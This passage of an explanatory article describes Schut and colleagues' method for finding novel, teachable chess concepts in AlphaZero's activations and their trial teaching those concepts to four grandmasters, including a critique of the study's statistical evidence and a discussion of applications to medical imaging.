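where *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is the layer's activation vector after step *t* of the preferred line and *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> the one after the same step of a rejected line. In words, the concept must be at least as present throughout the good plan as in the bad one. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps *v* simple. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so the search has to exclude it.) For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

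With just two units and two steps, the calculation might look like this.

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Unit 1 alone | Unit 2 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 | 2 > 1 | 5 > 3 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 1, 6 | 4 > 1 | 2 < 6 |

The second unit fails at step 2, so the simplest solution is a vector that uses only the first unit. In the actual study, each plan adds several comparisons, because rejected lines can branch off at different steps. Unlike finding a concept activation vector (CAV), this calculation needs no human labels.

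### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

This search produces many vectors, but most are useless for teaching because they represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, choose different moves. AlphaZero probably learned the better move in such a position late in training.

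They next tested whether another network could learn each concept. For every vector, they collected more positions in which the preferred line satisfies the same inequalities, and called these prototypes. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

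For the concepts shown in the paper, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought students to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach on the same kind of position. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was general chess skill.

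The last filter, for novelty, measured how well each concept's vector could be rebuilt from the directions found in AlphaZero's games and from those found in human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, no matter how many of them the calculation used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

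The novelty score shows that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it can't rule out that some player has already had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were the students. Each received three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried to solve new positions from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

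| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved after studying only 12 to 16 positions each, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. That is a large gain for people already among the best players in the world.

The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But given those rises and falls, the usual calculation across the 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. That would put the gain less than three standard errors from zero, which is still fairly good evidence. A cruder test that ignores the size of each change gives weaker evidence, since ten coin tosses would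 produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

Besides chance, the grandmasters' improvement could reflect differences between the positions they saw before and after the lesson. Schut and colleagues assigned the positions at random, but four per concept are too few to guarantee equal difficulty. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely in such experienced players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have tested it. The student networks had that control, and it showed that some of their improvement was general. The grandmasters had no such control group, so the study is much better evidence that they learned something from AlphaZero than that they learned these particular concepts. Schut and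 colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### Teaching without a name

The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, never a name or description for any concept. One example shows why the concepts would have been difficult to name. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn is not on h6.

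Chess players have names for every part of this, including provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen. The other published position for the same concept also involves a quiet preparatory move and an unusual sacrifice, this time of a pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in a few sentences about using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they acknowledge that exactly what the examples have in common may be unclear. The grandmaster who studied the concept still improved from none of four positions correct to two of four, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

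Experts may be able to use a feature that nobody can yet describe well, if they have good enough examples of it. That is encouraging for fields like pathology, which already teach largely by showing cases. A radiologist could study pairs of scans selected using a feature and then try to predict the diagnosis for new scans.

The chess study could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct answers because the program is much stronger than any grandmaster. A similar study in medicine could not treat a diagnostic network's outputs this way. The network may rely on traces of the scanner or a drainage tube in the image, so a doctor who learned to agree with it might be learning its mistakes. The correct answers would have to come from another source, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course.
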